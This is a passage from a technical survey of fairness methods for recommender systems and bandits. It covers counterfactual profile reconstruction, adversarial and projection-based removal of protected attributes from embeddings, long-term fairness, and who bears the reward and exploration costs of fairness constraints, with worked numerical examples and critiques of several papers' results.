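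These scores need some caution because the paper tests the new method against its own model. Nobody observes what a patient would have reported in another group, so the paper calculates the scores from counterfactuals that percentile matching produces. The choice of model seems to affect the results, because deleting education scored 0.10 in the earlier study and 0.17 in this one, with the same number of patients from the same trial.

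A better comparison uses patients simulated by a model fitted to the PowerED data, because their true counterfactuals are known. On these patients, percentile matching had the lowest scores for education, age and sex, between 0.10 and 0.11. For ethnicity it scored 0.091, worse than deleting the attribute (0.083) or using a simpler method that matches percentiles at each visit without considering earlier ones (0.053). Its advantage for ethnicity in the table may therefore be an artefact of how the methods were scored.

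### From weekly calls to recommendation logs

None of these tests used logs from a recommender. The closest used the Intern Health Study, the other real dataset in the distribution-mapping paper. In each of 26 weeks, 1,565 American medical interns either received a push notification or did not. Each intern's profile was their step count, sleep and mood, and the reward was the next week's mood. With sex as the protected attribute, the policy that used all the data had a score of 0.14. Deleting sex lowered this to 0.07, the additive method to 0.05 and percentile matching to 0.06. The last two methods thus lowered the score only slightly more than deletion did, perhaps because sex had little to do with the interns' records.

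The methods are harder to use in a recommender than in these settings. PowerED had three possible actions, while a music service has millions of songs, and the model has to predict how a profile changes after each one. Recommender profiles are also long. In a simulation with a 20-number profile, percentile matching needed more people than in the other simulations to reach a low score, and then did about as well as the additive method. Much of a recommender's profile consists of clicks, which fit neither method's assumptions, although a platform could use totals such as hours listened instead. The PyCFRL library also requires every user to have the same number of visits, which is possible in a 12-week trial but not on a shopping site.

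These methods also learn from stored records. A bandit recommender learns while it serves users, so in the early rounds it would have to rebuild profiles with a model that is still poor. Neither paper bounds the unfairness during that period.

### Equal decisions and widening gaps

Counterfactual fairness applies to decisions, and equal decisions can widen the gap between groups. Suppose each course on the training platform raises a majority user's skill by 0.3 points and a minority user's by 0.2, because the lessons use examples familiar to the majority. If the platform recommends ten courses to each user, its decisions are counterfactually fair at every visit, but the majority user gains 3 points and the minority user gains 2. The minority user would need 15 courses to gain 3 points, but then the recommendations would depend on ethnicity.

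Long-term fairness concerns whether a system's decisions close or widen such gaps over time. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, define it with a causal graph covering several rounds. They measure the effect of the protected attribute on a decision at a chosen later step, counting only paths through features that earlier decisions can change. In their simplest case, they measure short-term fairness by the direct effect of the attribute on the decision at each step.

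Hu and Zhang tested their method on simulated bank loans to 5,000 applicants over five steps. At every step, one group's finances improved by 1.0 and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decided. Repaying a loan improved them further, and defaulting set them back. For three ordinary models, two of which had a fairness rule for single decisions, the long-term gap grew from between 0.06 and 0.18 at the first step to between 0.34 and 0.48 at the fifth. Hu and Zhang's method reduced its long-term gap from 0.040 to 0.002 and kept the short-term gap at 0.012 or less. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 69%, while the other models' accuracy at the last step was between 73% and 92%. The method also had the advantage of being given the exact effect of loans on people's finances.

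Hu and Zhang's measure depends only on the bank's decision at the last step, not on the applicants' finances. A bank that approved everyone would get a perfect score of zero even if one group fell into debt. This may partly explain why their method could satisfy both kinds of fairness at once, though they warn that there may be a trade-off between the two.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, report that *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (2024) showed that forbidding any direct effect of the attribute on decisions can hinder long-term fairness. The training platform has this problem because it cannot recommend 15 courses to one group and 10 to the other without using ethnicity.

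Lear and Zhang's criterion for long-term fairness, qualification gain parity, requires that the total expected improvement, in a credit score for example, be the same for both groups. They split any difference into three parts: the immediate gains from the policy's decisions, the delayed gains from the situations those decisions lead to, and the change that would have happened without treatment.

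They compare this with a short-term rule called benefit fairness, under which people who would benefit equally from a treatment must have the same chance of receiving it. The two are compatible if both groups contain the same mix of people who would benefit a lot and a little. Otherwise they can conflict. Suppose an advanced course gives 2 points to users with earlier training and 1 point to the rest, and the platform recommends it to 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, regardless of ethnicity. If half of the majority and a quarter of the minority have earlier training, the average gains are

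$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.9 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.25 \times 0.8 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.55.$$

The platform treats people with equal prospects equally, and the majority still moves ahead.

In loan simulations based on data from two lenders, both versions of Lear and Zhang's method produced smaller differences in gains than three existing algorithms. Adding a penalty for violating benefit fairness reduced the part of the difference due to immediate gains, which supports their argument that the two goals can work together. The penalty also tended to lower the bank's profit. Training reduced the delayed part much less, and this part is harder for a recommender because it comes from the histories that earlier recommendations created.

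Lear and Zhang also advise asking why benefits differ between groups. If the minority learns less from a course because of the examples in its lessons, the platform could rewrite those lessons so that equal recommendations produce equal gains.

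## Removing the protected attribute from learned user profiles

Rebuilding a user's history under another attribute value works when the profile is a few named numbers, such as a pain score and a mood rating. Large recommenders usually describe each user by an embedding instead, a list of perhaps 64 numbers trained to predict which items the user chooses. These numbers have no names, so a designer cannot place them in a causal graph and ask which ones gender affects. They can still reveal gender, because men and women tend to choose different items. *RAID* (2025) cites earlier work in which a simple classifier predicted users' gender from their film ratings. Most fairness methods for these systems therefore try to remove information about the attribute from the embedding.

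### Training against a classifier

Li and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness compares the mix of lists a group would see. They argued that gender can affect the recommendations only through the embedding, and concluded that the recommendations are counterfactually fair if the embedding is independent of gender.

Their method passes each embedding through a filter, a small neural network that returns a new embedding of the same length. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the filtered embedding. The recommender and the filter learn together by minimising

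$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommender's error and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's. The minus sign rewards the filter when the adversary guesses badly. After each update of the recommender and filter, the adversary gets ten updates to catch up. The designer sets $\lambda$. If it is too large, the filter can return the same list for everyone, which hides gender perfectly and ends personalisation.

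Because users choose which attributes to protect, one version of the method trains a separate filter for every combination, which takes 7 filters for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. The other version trains one filter per attribute and averages the outputs of the filters for the attributes the user selects.

To test the result, Li and colleagues trained new classifiers, called attackers, on the filtered embeddings and scored them by AUC (area under the curve). For gender, AUC is the probability that the attacker gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. If two women score 0.9 and 0.6 and two men score 0.7 and 0.2, the woman is ahead in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. These are the gender results on MovieLens-1M, a public set of a million film ratings by 6,040 users, for four recommenders:

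| Recommender | AUC, no filter | One filter per combination | Averaged filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMF | 0.770 | 0.539 | 0.553 |
| BiasedMF | 0.787 | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| DeepModel | 0.717 | 0.555 | 0.537 |
| DMF | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.500 |

Filtering reduced accuracy only slightly. When BiasedMF ranked a film the user had rated together with 100 others, it put that film in the top five 64.7% of the time. This fell to 63.1% with gender filtered out and to 61.2% with gender, age and occupation filtered out. However, the attackers had the same design as the adversary that the filter was trained against, so a different kind of classifier might recover more information about these attributes.

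Later papers change how the attribute is removed. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) also gives the adversary the user's true response to the item, so that the filter removes only the information about the attribute that does not help predict that response. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the adversary with a statistical measure of dependence. On MovieLens, this method reduced the measured difference in how men's and women's top-ten lists are spread over the films from 0.292 to 0.118, with slightly better accuracy than the unfiltered recommender. An adversarial method reduced the difference to 0.153.

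### Projection in a language-model recommender

A recommender built on a language model reads a prompt, such as a list of films the user has watched, and names the next one. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, start from a Llama model with a billion parameters, which turns each prompt into a vector. They train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vector, delete the direction it uses, and repeat until the prediction fails. If the rows of $W$ are the classifiers' weights, this amounts to multiplying the vector by

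$$P = I - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W.$$

If gender shows only in the first of two coordinates, then $W = (1, 0)$ and $P$ turns $(3, 5)$ into $(0, 5)$.

A linear classifier misses some patterns, such as women's values lying near zero and men's lying far from it on both sides. Cui and colleagues therefore add 4,096 features, each the cosine of a random combination of the coordinates, so that the classifier can detect such patterns. They compute the projection for the enlarged vector but keep only the block of $P$ that acts on the original coordinates, because the rest of the model expects a vector of the original length.

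Keeping only that block can leave the protected attribute predictable from the profile. For example, with one original coordinate, one added feature and classifier weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the block is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. The method then only multiplies the coordinate by 0.64, so a classifier can predict gender from it as easily as before.

When there are several attributes to remove, a gate gives each projection a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If gender, age and occupation each get a weight of one third, the method removes only a third of the gender component and leaves the rest readable. Small trainable modules called adapters then restore accuracy. They are trained only on the recommendation error, with no penalty for bringing gender back. To guard against this, the method measures leakage after every pass through the training data and recomputes the projections if leakage is too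 high.

Cui and colleagues measure leakage by the average distance of the AUC from 0.5, in percentage points. The accuracy figure is how often the model ranks the true item first among 100 candidates. In these tests the method removed three attributes at once:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Leakage before | Leakage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, with viewing history | 58.0% | 56.1% | 17.8 | 0.17 |
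| MovieLens, without history | 45.2% | 43.2% | 19.7 | 0.78 |
| Insurance products | 57.7% | 57.4% | 5.5 | 0.13 |

These results are hard to accept as they stand, for two reasons. Removing gender alone lowered accuracy in the first test from 58.0% to 39.7%, yet removing gender, age and occupation together lowered it by only two points. The adapters may explain this, since Cui and colleagues designed them for several attributes. The leakage figures are also lower than chance allows. Even if an embedding held no information, the AUC of an attacker tested on all 6,040 users, split evenly into two classes, would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.6 points, and by more for small classes such as single occupations. An average difference of 0.17 points suggests that the attacker learned nothing and gave nearly everyone the same score, which produces an AUC of 0.5 whatever the embedding contains.

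Removing an attribute from a model's internal representations may also fail to make its recommendations less sensitive to that attribute. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of prompts with the same history, one describing the user as a woman and the other as a man. They then projected out the gender direction in the five layers most sensitive to gender. In Qwen3-32B, the difference between the internal representations of the two prompts fell by a factor of 7.8 for films, but the difference between the two recommendation lists, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.36 to 0.76. The difference between the lists also rose in both tests of a smaller Qwen model, from 0.40 to 0.50 for films and from 0.38 to 0.59 for books. Cui and colleagues used a different projection and do not report how often the recommendations change.

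### Fairness strength as a setting

Li and colleagues' method fixes the strength of the protection during training. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026; a different team from the one behind CCLB) introduces Cofair, which trains five strengths at once. Cofair has one shared network and a small adapter for each strength, so the operator can change strength by switching adapters, without retraining.

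Each level has its own adversary term, whose weight adjusts during training. Another penalty applies whenever moving to a stricter level would make an individual user's gender easier to guess. This penalty discourages such cases but does not rule them out, though Chen, Chen and Zhao present it as a guarantee that no user loses protection at a stricter level.

The Cofair paper tests its method on MovieLens and on listening records from Last.fm, with gender as the protected attribute. For each fairness level, it reports accuracy, a ranking score that gives more credit for placing the right items near the top, and list difference, which compares men's and women's top-ten lists.

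| Level | Accuracy | List difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.251 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0.233 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 0.191 | 0.189 |

Moving from the loosest to the strictest level reduced the list difference by 30% and accuracy by 5%. Cofair also trained faster than four other methods in three of the four combinations of dataset and recommender.

Chen, Chen and Zhao report no attacker's AUC, so their results do not show how well a classifier could still guess gender. Their theory does not show this either. It bounds the gap between the groups' average predicted scores by the best score any adversary can achieve. That bound is always at least 1, because an adversary that treats all users alike scores 1, and the gap can never exceed 1 anyway, because predicted scores run from 0 to 1. Their proof does support a useful bound, the adversary's best score minus 1,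 but this requires the best score over all possible adversaries, and the training uses only one small network.

### A generative sequential recommender

*Alleviating User-Sensitive Bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* (Liu, Wu and Zhu, 2025) uses a diffusion model. During training, the system adds random noise in steps to the embeddings of the items in a user's history, and a network learns to generate the next item by removing the noise. A separate classifier predicts the protected attribute from the noisy sequence. The system stops adding noise once the classifier's confidence is 0.5 or less, or after 15 steps.

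The system also summarises each user's interests in three vectors and uses them to correct the generated item. Training penalises any similarity between these interest vectors and a vector that encodes the protected attribute. In a second stage, other user features replace the attribute vector.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on Amazon beauty products, MovieLens films and Yelp restaurants. Only the film test uses a protected attribute, gender. The other two use how generous a user's ratings are and how active the user is. The method lost no accuracy. On MovieLens, it ranked the true next film in the top ten of 201 candidates 73.2% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the best model without a fairness rule and 45.4% for an earlier fair model.

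Liu and colleagues measured leakage by macro-F1 instead of AUC. The F1 score for women combines the share of women the classifier finds with the share of its "woman" guesses that are right, and macro-F1 averages the scores for women and men. Their method scored 0.2205, compared with 0.41 to 0.50 for the models without a fairness rule, and they interpreted the lower score as greater fairness. MovieLens-1M has 1,709 women among its 6,040 users, so a classifier that labels everyone a woman has an F1 of 0.441 for women and 0 for men, which also gives a macro-F1 of 0.2205. Labeling users by coin toss would score about 0.475. The classifier most likely gave every user the same label. If so, the result doesn't show whether another classifier could still find gender.

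### Independence and invariance

If one of these methods worked perfectly, no classifier could guess gender from the embedding. The embedding would then be independent of gender, meaning that each value is equally common among men and women. Counterfactual fairness for an individual requires invariance, meaning that the user's embedding would have been the same had their gender been different.

The job platform shows the difference. Women's past clicks are spread evenly from 1 to 7 and men's from 3 to 9, because being male adds two. Suppose a filter replaces each click count with a code equal to the count, except that 8 becomes 1 and 9 becomes 2. Every code from 1 to 7 is then equally common in both groups, so even the best attacker has an AUC of exactly 0.5 at predicting gender from the code. But the woman with three past clicks has code 3, and if she were a man, she would have five clicks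 and code 5. Every other user's code would also change if their gender did.

A recommender that learns from the code would show her the general advertisement, but would have shown her the engineering one had she been a man. The system made the same mistake when it did not have gender as an input.

A filter given the user's gender can recover each person's interest by subtracting two from men's counts. Without the gender, an invariant filter must give the same code to 1 and 3, to 3 and 5, and so on. The code then shows only whether the count is odd or even, which gives no information about interest. Li and colleagues' training also uses known users' own labels to adjust their embeddings, so it could in effect make the subtraction. Cui and colleagues apply the same projection to men and women.

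The code does satisfy Li and colleagues' own definition, which here applies only to women as a group or men as a group. But their argument can fail even for that definition when users have other features that gender does not affect. Suppose half of each gender lives in the north, and the embedding is 1 for northern women and southern men and 0 for everyone else. The embedding alone gives no information about gender, but every northern woman would lose the recommendations that come with a 1 if she were a man. The definition requires the embedding to be independent of gender among users who share such features.

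Invariance can also hold without independence. In the earlier example, a system shows shipping jobs to people born in a port city, and a person's ethnicity does not affect their birthplace. If 80% of the minority and 10% of other users were born there, an attacker who sees only birthplace has an AUC of 0.85, even though changing a person's ethnicity would not change their recommendations. Adversarial training would remove birthplace from the profile, making the system less accurate without making it counterfactually fairer.

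Silva describes three conditions under which independence does give invariance: the attribute shares no hidden causes with the rest of the profile, each feature is the attribute's effect plus noise that would stay the same under any attribute value, and the system uses only linear functions of the feature and the attribute. Any such function that is independent of the attribute depends only on the noise. The job platform meets the first two conditions, but the code breaks the third. The result fails if the noise could differ between the two versions of a person, as it does in Silva's earlier example when $\rho = 0.5$.

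*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies wider conditions under which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group criterion. The attribute must have no causes in the model, its link with the outcome must be spurious, and no causal effects may cancel exactly. The criterion depends on how the data arose. If the attribute distorts only how outcomes are recorded, the criterion is demographic parity, which holds when the embedding is independent of the attribute. If the outcome and the attribute affect who enters the data, the criterion is equal error rates across groups, which is close to what the adversary in *When Popularity Fails* enforces.

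The assumption that effects never cancel exactly is a poor fit for adversarial filters. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in ordinary data, but adversarial training rewards any filter that produces it. The job platform's code, for example, cancels gender's effect on the distribution while leaving it in place for every individual. Minimizing recommendation error discourages this on the platform, because a person's interest predicts clicks better than the code does, but it does not ensure invariance.

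### What a bandit inherits

All of these papers use fixed logs. A bandit that uses filtered embeddings as contexts keeps collecting new data, and users' responses can reveal the attribute even if everyone sees the same items. Suppose the system explores by showing everyone items from a category that men click 50% of the time and women 30% of the time. An attacker predicting gender from the filtered embedding alone has an AUC of 0.5. Adding one of a user's new responses raises it to 0.60, ten raise it to 0.82, and a hundred raise it above 0.99. If the platform retrains its embeddings on these responses, it has to remove gender again.

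Graph-based recommenders build each user's embedding partly from the embeddings of other users who chose the same items. Xu and colleagues describe how this passes sensitive information from user to user. For example, the embedding of a new user who clicks on a few films popular with men picks up some of the pattern in male users' embeddings.

Each new filter also changes the meaning of the contexts, so the weights that a bandit like CCLB learned before retraining no longer apply. The platform has to recompute the contexts for the whole log and fit the weights again.

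Removing gender also hides how uncertain the system is about a group. In the earlier example of an item that the system had shown to 99 men and 3 women, the margin of error was 0.1 for a man and 0.5 for a woman. If gender were the only feature and the filter removed it, the margin would be about 0.1 for everyone. The system would stop exploring for women, although its estimate comes almost entirely from men's clicks.

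The reward-based test fails in a similar way when the bandit cannot distinguish men from women. If men finish a course 60% of the time and women 20% of the time, a bandit that sees equal numbers of each estimates 40% for both. Switching a user's gender doesn't change the bandit's context, so the test measures a counterfactual gap of zero for every item. To find the real gap of 40 percentage points, the platform has to keep gender in a separate record and compare the rewards there.

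## What the constraint costs in reward, and who pays

A fair recommender earns less than an unconstrained one for two reasons. It gives up rewarding items that fail the fairness test, and it spends rounds finding out which items those are. Over $T$ rounds the total loss is

$$\underbrace{T(\mu^{*}-\mu^{\text{fair}})}_{\text{permanent cost}} \;+\; \underbrace{T\mu^{\text{fair}}-\text{reward earned}}_{\text{learning cost}},$$

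where $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best policy without a fairness rule and $\mu^{\text{fair}}$ is the average reward of the fair oracle. The permanent cost grows with every round. The learning cost is regret against the fair oracle, and the regret bounds for fair bandits describe only this part.

Xue and colleagues separate the two losses for their Lipschitz rule, which limits how fast the probability of showing an item may change between similar people. Suppose users have one feature $x$, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the first of two items earns $x - 0.5$ more than the second. The best fair policy raises the first item's probability from 0 to 1 along a straight line of slope $L$ centred on 0.5. This loses $1/(24L^2)$ in reward per round. Over 10,000 rounds, even a system that knows every reward loses about 17 clicks at $L=5$ and 417 at $L=1$.

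### The two costs with four items

In the earlier example with items A to D, let half of the 10,000 users be men, and set $\tau = 0.1$.

| Items available | Policy | Men | Women | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Best without the constraint: A to men, D to women | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6,000 |
| A, B, C, D | Fair oracle: B to everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| A, B, C | Best without the constraint: A to men, B to women | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5,500 |
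| A, B, C | Fair oracle: B to everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

With all four items, the constraint reduces clicks by 1,000, with losses for both groups, although the unconstrained policy already gave them equal rewards. The whole loss comes from testing each item separately, which rules out A for men and D for women. Without D, the constraint reduces men's clicks by 500 without increasing women's.

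The permanent cost soon outgrows the learning cost. The last two columns show the $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$ rates, ignoring constants.

| Rounds | Permanent cost at 0.1 per round | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 464 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 215,000 |

In a simulation, negative regret against the fair oracle gives a lower bound on the reward permanently lost to the constraint. No algorithm can expect to earn more than $T\mu^{*}$, so if one beats the fair oracle by 300 clicks on average, at least 300 clicks are lost to the constraint.

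### The benchmark in F-UCB's bound

Huang and colleagues define F-UCB's regret against the best policy in the whole policy space, the benchmark they also use for D-UCB, which has no fairness rule. In the four-item example, a system that stays within the threshold in every round has regret of at least $0.1\,T$. Their regret bound grows only as $\sqrt T$, so it must eventually fail for such a system. If gender is the only user feature, there are 8 cells. With $\tau = 0.1$, 95% confidence and a safe policy that has no gap, the bound is about $570\sqrt T$, which drops below $0.1\,T$ after about 32 million rounds.

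The proof idea comes from *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), which studies actions with an unknown reward and an unknown cost. The policy's expected cost must stay below a threshold in every round. The paper measures regret against the best policy that meets this constraint.

Their argument depends on that choice. It uses the random mixture described earlier, which plays the benchmark policy with probability $\eta$ and the safe policy otherwise. Suppose the safe policy has a known gap of zero, the benchmark's gap is $g$, and the margin of error is $w$. The mixture passes if $\eta(g+w) \le \tau$, so the largest possible share is $\tau/(g+w)$, up to 1. At $\tau = 0.1$:

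| Margin of error $w$ | Share if $g = 0.1$ (fair) | Share if $g = 0.4$ (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The mixture earns less reward than the benchmark, and the proof covers the difference by enlarging the bonus for uncertain rewards. This works when the benchmark is fair, because the difference and the bonus shrink together. If the benchmark is unfair, its share of the mixture never exceeds a quarter, so the mixture's average reward stays at $0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.525$ while the bonus vanishes, leaving a permanent loss of 0.075 per round. The proof therefore needs the best fair policy as its benchmark, and the definition in the F-UCB paper is most likely a slip.

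A policy's regret depends on the benchmark. Showing B to everyone for 10,000 rounds has a regret of 1,000 against the unconstrained policy. The regret is 250 against the best mixture with an average gap of 0.1, the benchmark in Chen and colleagues' main theorem, and zero against the fair oracle that Huh and colleagues use.

### Levelling down

An unconstrained system that knows all the rewards gives each user the item with the highest expected reward for them. The item-by-item constraint can only remove items from that choice, so it cannot raise any user's expected reward. If the recorded reward is the user's benefit, the constraint leaves some people worse off and nobody better off.

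Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They criticise group measures, such as equal accuracy for men and women, because a classifier can satisfy them by getting worse for the group it served better without improving results for the other group. Fair-LinUCB did something similar in the earlier simulation where it closed a small gap by lowering both groups' rewards.

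Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on a long dispute in moral philosophy. A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, has to say that abolishing public housing improves matters in one respect if it ends an unequal distribution of housing. Critics answer that an outcome can't be better if it is better for no one. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that few egalitarians are strict, and that most also give weight to people's welfare. They also argue that levelling down can insult the people it is meant to protect. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, which gave Black residents formal equality but no pool. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

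F-UCB does not favour disadvantaged groups, although Huang and colleagues present it in their ethics statement as a protection especially for them. It limits the absolute size of the gap, so it also removes items that work unusually well for a disadvantaged group. If the catalogue contains B, C and D, the constraint removes D for women and lowers their reward from 0.6 to 0.5, while men keep 0.5. A limit only on gaps that favour the better-off group would leave D available.

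Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some cases, such as when a good is scarce and one group has an entrenched advantage in getting it. Their example is college sports funding, where matching the men's budget for every team would be unaffordable. They also cite Benton County, Oregon, which supported excluded same-sex couples by suspending all marriage licences while the courts considered same-sex marriage.

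The first exception applies to some recommenders. If A is a lesson video, a man who watches it takes nothing from a woman, and withholding it from him hurts him without helping her. If A advertises ten vacancies, every man who applies lowers the women's chances. Women may gain when the platform stops showing it to men, although the click data show only a loss. Benefits that accumulate over many visits, like the extra clicks on the job platform, can also entrench an advantage that isn't visible in a single round.

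### Minimum levels instead of small gaps

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to receive at least a stated level of some benefit. Lowering one group's rate helps satisfy such a constraint only if it helps another group reach the minimum.

One demonstration uses the Adult census records, with a separate decision threshold for each group. The unconstrained classifier gave women positive decisions much less often than men. Enforcing demographic parity raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. Requiring a minimum rate instead raised the women's rate until it met the men's, and raising the minimum further increased both. A minimum rate typically gives lower accuracy than an equality rule that reaches the same level of equality. A lower minimum brought women to the rate they had under parity without lowering the men's, and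 was more accurate than parity, but it left a gap between the groups. These results are from the training data, because the test data gave noisier curves.

In the recommender without D, a minimum reward of 0.5 for every user allows A for men and B for women, so it keeps all 5,500 clicks. But it would still allow A for men even if they clicked it 90% of the time. A minimum of 0.6 is impossible for women, because no item in the catalogue gives them that much. A bandit can only choose among existing items, so raising the women's reward means commissioning something like D, which the item-by-item test would reject.

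The minimum rule also drops the counterfactual test, since it checks only whether women get enough, not whether a particular woman would have got more had she been a man. A designer could combine the rule with a wider threshold on the gap.

### The unavoidable loss in prediction

The item-based definition has its own permanent cost. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculated it for predictors. They assume that the hidden causes $U$ are independent of the protected attribute $A$, and that the profile and the attribute together determine $U$. Under these assumptions, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor is a weighted average:

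$$\phi_{\text{fair}}(x,a) = P(A{=}a)\,\phi^{*}(x,a) + P(A{=}1{-}a)\,\phi^{*}(x',1{-}a).$$

Here $\phi^{*}$ is the most accurate predictor without a fairness rule, and $x'$ is the profile the person would have had with the other attribute value. For squared error, the unavoidable increase in average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)\;\mathbb{E}_U\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A{=}0])^2\big].$$

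The loss depends only on how much the attribute changes the outcome among people with the same hidden causes. It is zero on the original job platform, where clicks depend only on interest. In the variant where men click 10 percentage points more often than women with the same interest, a woman with interest 3 has a 30% chance of clicking and a man with interest 3 has a 40% chance. If the groups are equal in size, the fair prediction for both is 35%, and the average squared error rises by $0.25 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0025$.

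When one group is small, it bears most of the error. If 90% of users are women, the fair prediction is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.31$, which is off by 0.01 for women and 0.09 for men. The average loss falls to 0.0009, but the squared error per man is 81 times that per woman.

In a recommender, a prediction error reduces clicks only if it changes which item the user sees. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the platform could show users with interest 3 a different advertisement.

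| Click rate of the other advertisement | Best for women | Best for men | Fair choice for both | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | engineering | engineering | engineering | nobody |
| 34% | other | engineering | engineering | women, by 4 points |
| 36% | other | engineering | other | men, by 4 points |

A counterfactually fair predictor can lower the reward of the group that clicks less, but the same 5-point error can also leave reward unchanged.

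Errors in the reconstructed profiles increase prediction error further. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the counterfactual profile is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the prediction changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the profile, the remaining unfairness is at most $L\varepsilon$. In the job platform variant with equal groups, each past click moves the prediction by 0.1, so an error of one click in the counterfactual history can make the predictions for two versions of the same person differ by 0.1. The average squared error above the optimum can then rise from 0.0025 to 0.01.

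Biased data can also cause part of an apparent loss of accuracy. Anthis and Veitch show that, under some kinds of selection into the training data, the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one for the population without that selection. The loss in the logged data would then disappear once the system served everyone. This does not remove the loss in the example with A to D, because its figures are the users' true rewards.

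### Who pays for exploration

A system can also reduce one group's reward more than another's while it learns. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) gives an example with two equally common groups, here called students and staff. Students can see items 1 and 2, and staff can see items 1 and 3. Item 1 is the worst for both groups, but the system has to show it often enough to establish that. Suppose the click rates of the three items are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the system needs to show item 1 500 times. Each showing loses an expected 0.1 clicks if the user is a student and 0.3 if the user is on the staff.

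| Rule for sharing the 500 showings | Students | Staff | Students' loss | Staff's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total loss | 500 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | 375 | 125 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Nash bargaining | 250 | 250 | 25 | 75 | 100 |

An algorithm that minimises total regret makes students do all the exploring, and staff benefit from what it learns. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) studies the rule in the second row. If each group learned alone, students would lose 50 clicks and staff 150. Nash bargaining maximises the product of the two groups' savings relative to those losses. Here it splits the showings evenly but doubles the total loss.

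In a counterfactually fair bandit, learning and the fairness constraint can reduce reward for different groups. Without D, a system that explores by showing A, B and C at random gets an average of 0.533 clicks per round from men and 0.4 from women. Over 1,000 such rounds, men click about 17 more times than under the fair oracle, and women click 50 fewer times. Once the system applies the constraint, men lose 0.1 clicks per round compared with the unconstrained policy.

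When a group is rare, exploring efficiently can mean showing its members random items more often than everyone else. In the earlier calculation with 2% women, 10,000 random rounds gave a standard error of 0.036 for the gap, and nearly all of that uncertainty came from the 200 rounds with women. Keeping those 200 rounds but exploring with only 1,000 of the 9,800 men raises the standard error to 0.039. This spares 8,800 men with little loss of accuracy, but every woman would see a random item, compared with about one man in ten. In Huh and colleagues' adaptive algorithm, a single user with wide ranges can trigger exploration for hundreds of later arrivals, whoever they are.

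*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, 2018) studies how the presence of a majority changes a minority's rewards. If users' profiles are varied enough, the harm to the minority nearly disappears under a greedy algorithm, which always shows the item with the best current estimate. That result is for bandits without a fairness rule, and it does not help in a case like the two worlds with identical clicks, where no data on actual users can reveal the gap.

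The experiments on F-UCB and CCLB, and Huh and colleagues' comparison, report regret as a total over all users, so they don't show how much reward each group lost. Reporting regret by group would need no new runs, because a simulation records each user's attribute.

### Choosing the threshold

A tight threshold keeps users from seeing their best items and reduces the platform's clicks. It also slows learning, since halving $\tau$ roughly quadruples the data needed to certify an item. A loose threshold allows a gap of up to $\tau$ in every round. At $\tau = 0.1$, someone who visits 100 times can lose up to 10 clicks because of their gender or race.

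The permanent loss in reward often changes in jumps as the threshold $\tau$ changes. In the four-item example, it is 1,000 clicks at every threshold below 0.4 and zero from 0.4 upwards, so tightening $\tau$ from 0.3 to 0.1 gives nobody more protection and only slows learning. A platform with reward estimates can calculate this loss for each candidate threshold and see how much reward it is trading for fairness. Setting $\tau$ just below 0.4 gives up 0.1 clicks per recommendation to avoid a gap of 0.4. Without D, the whole loss falls on men.

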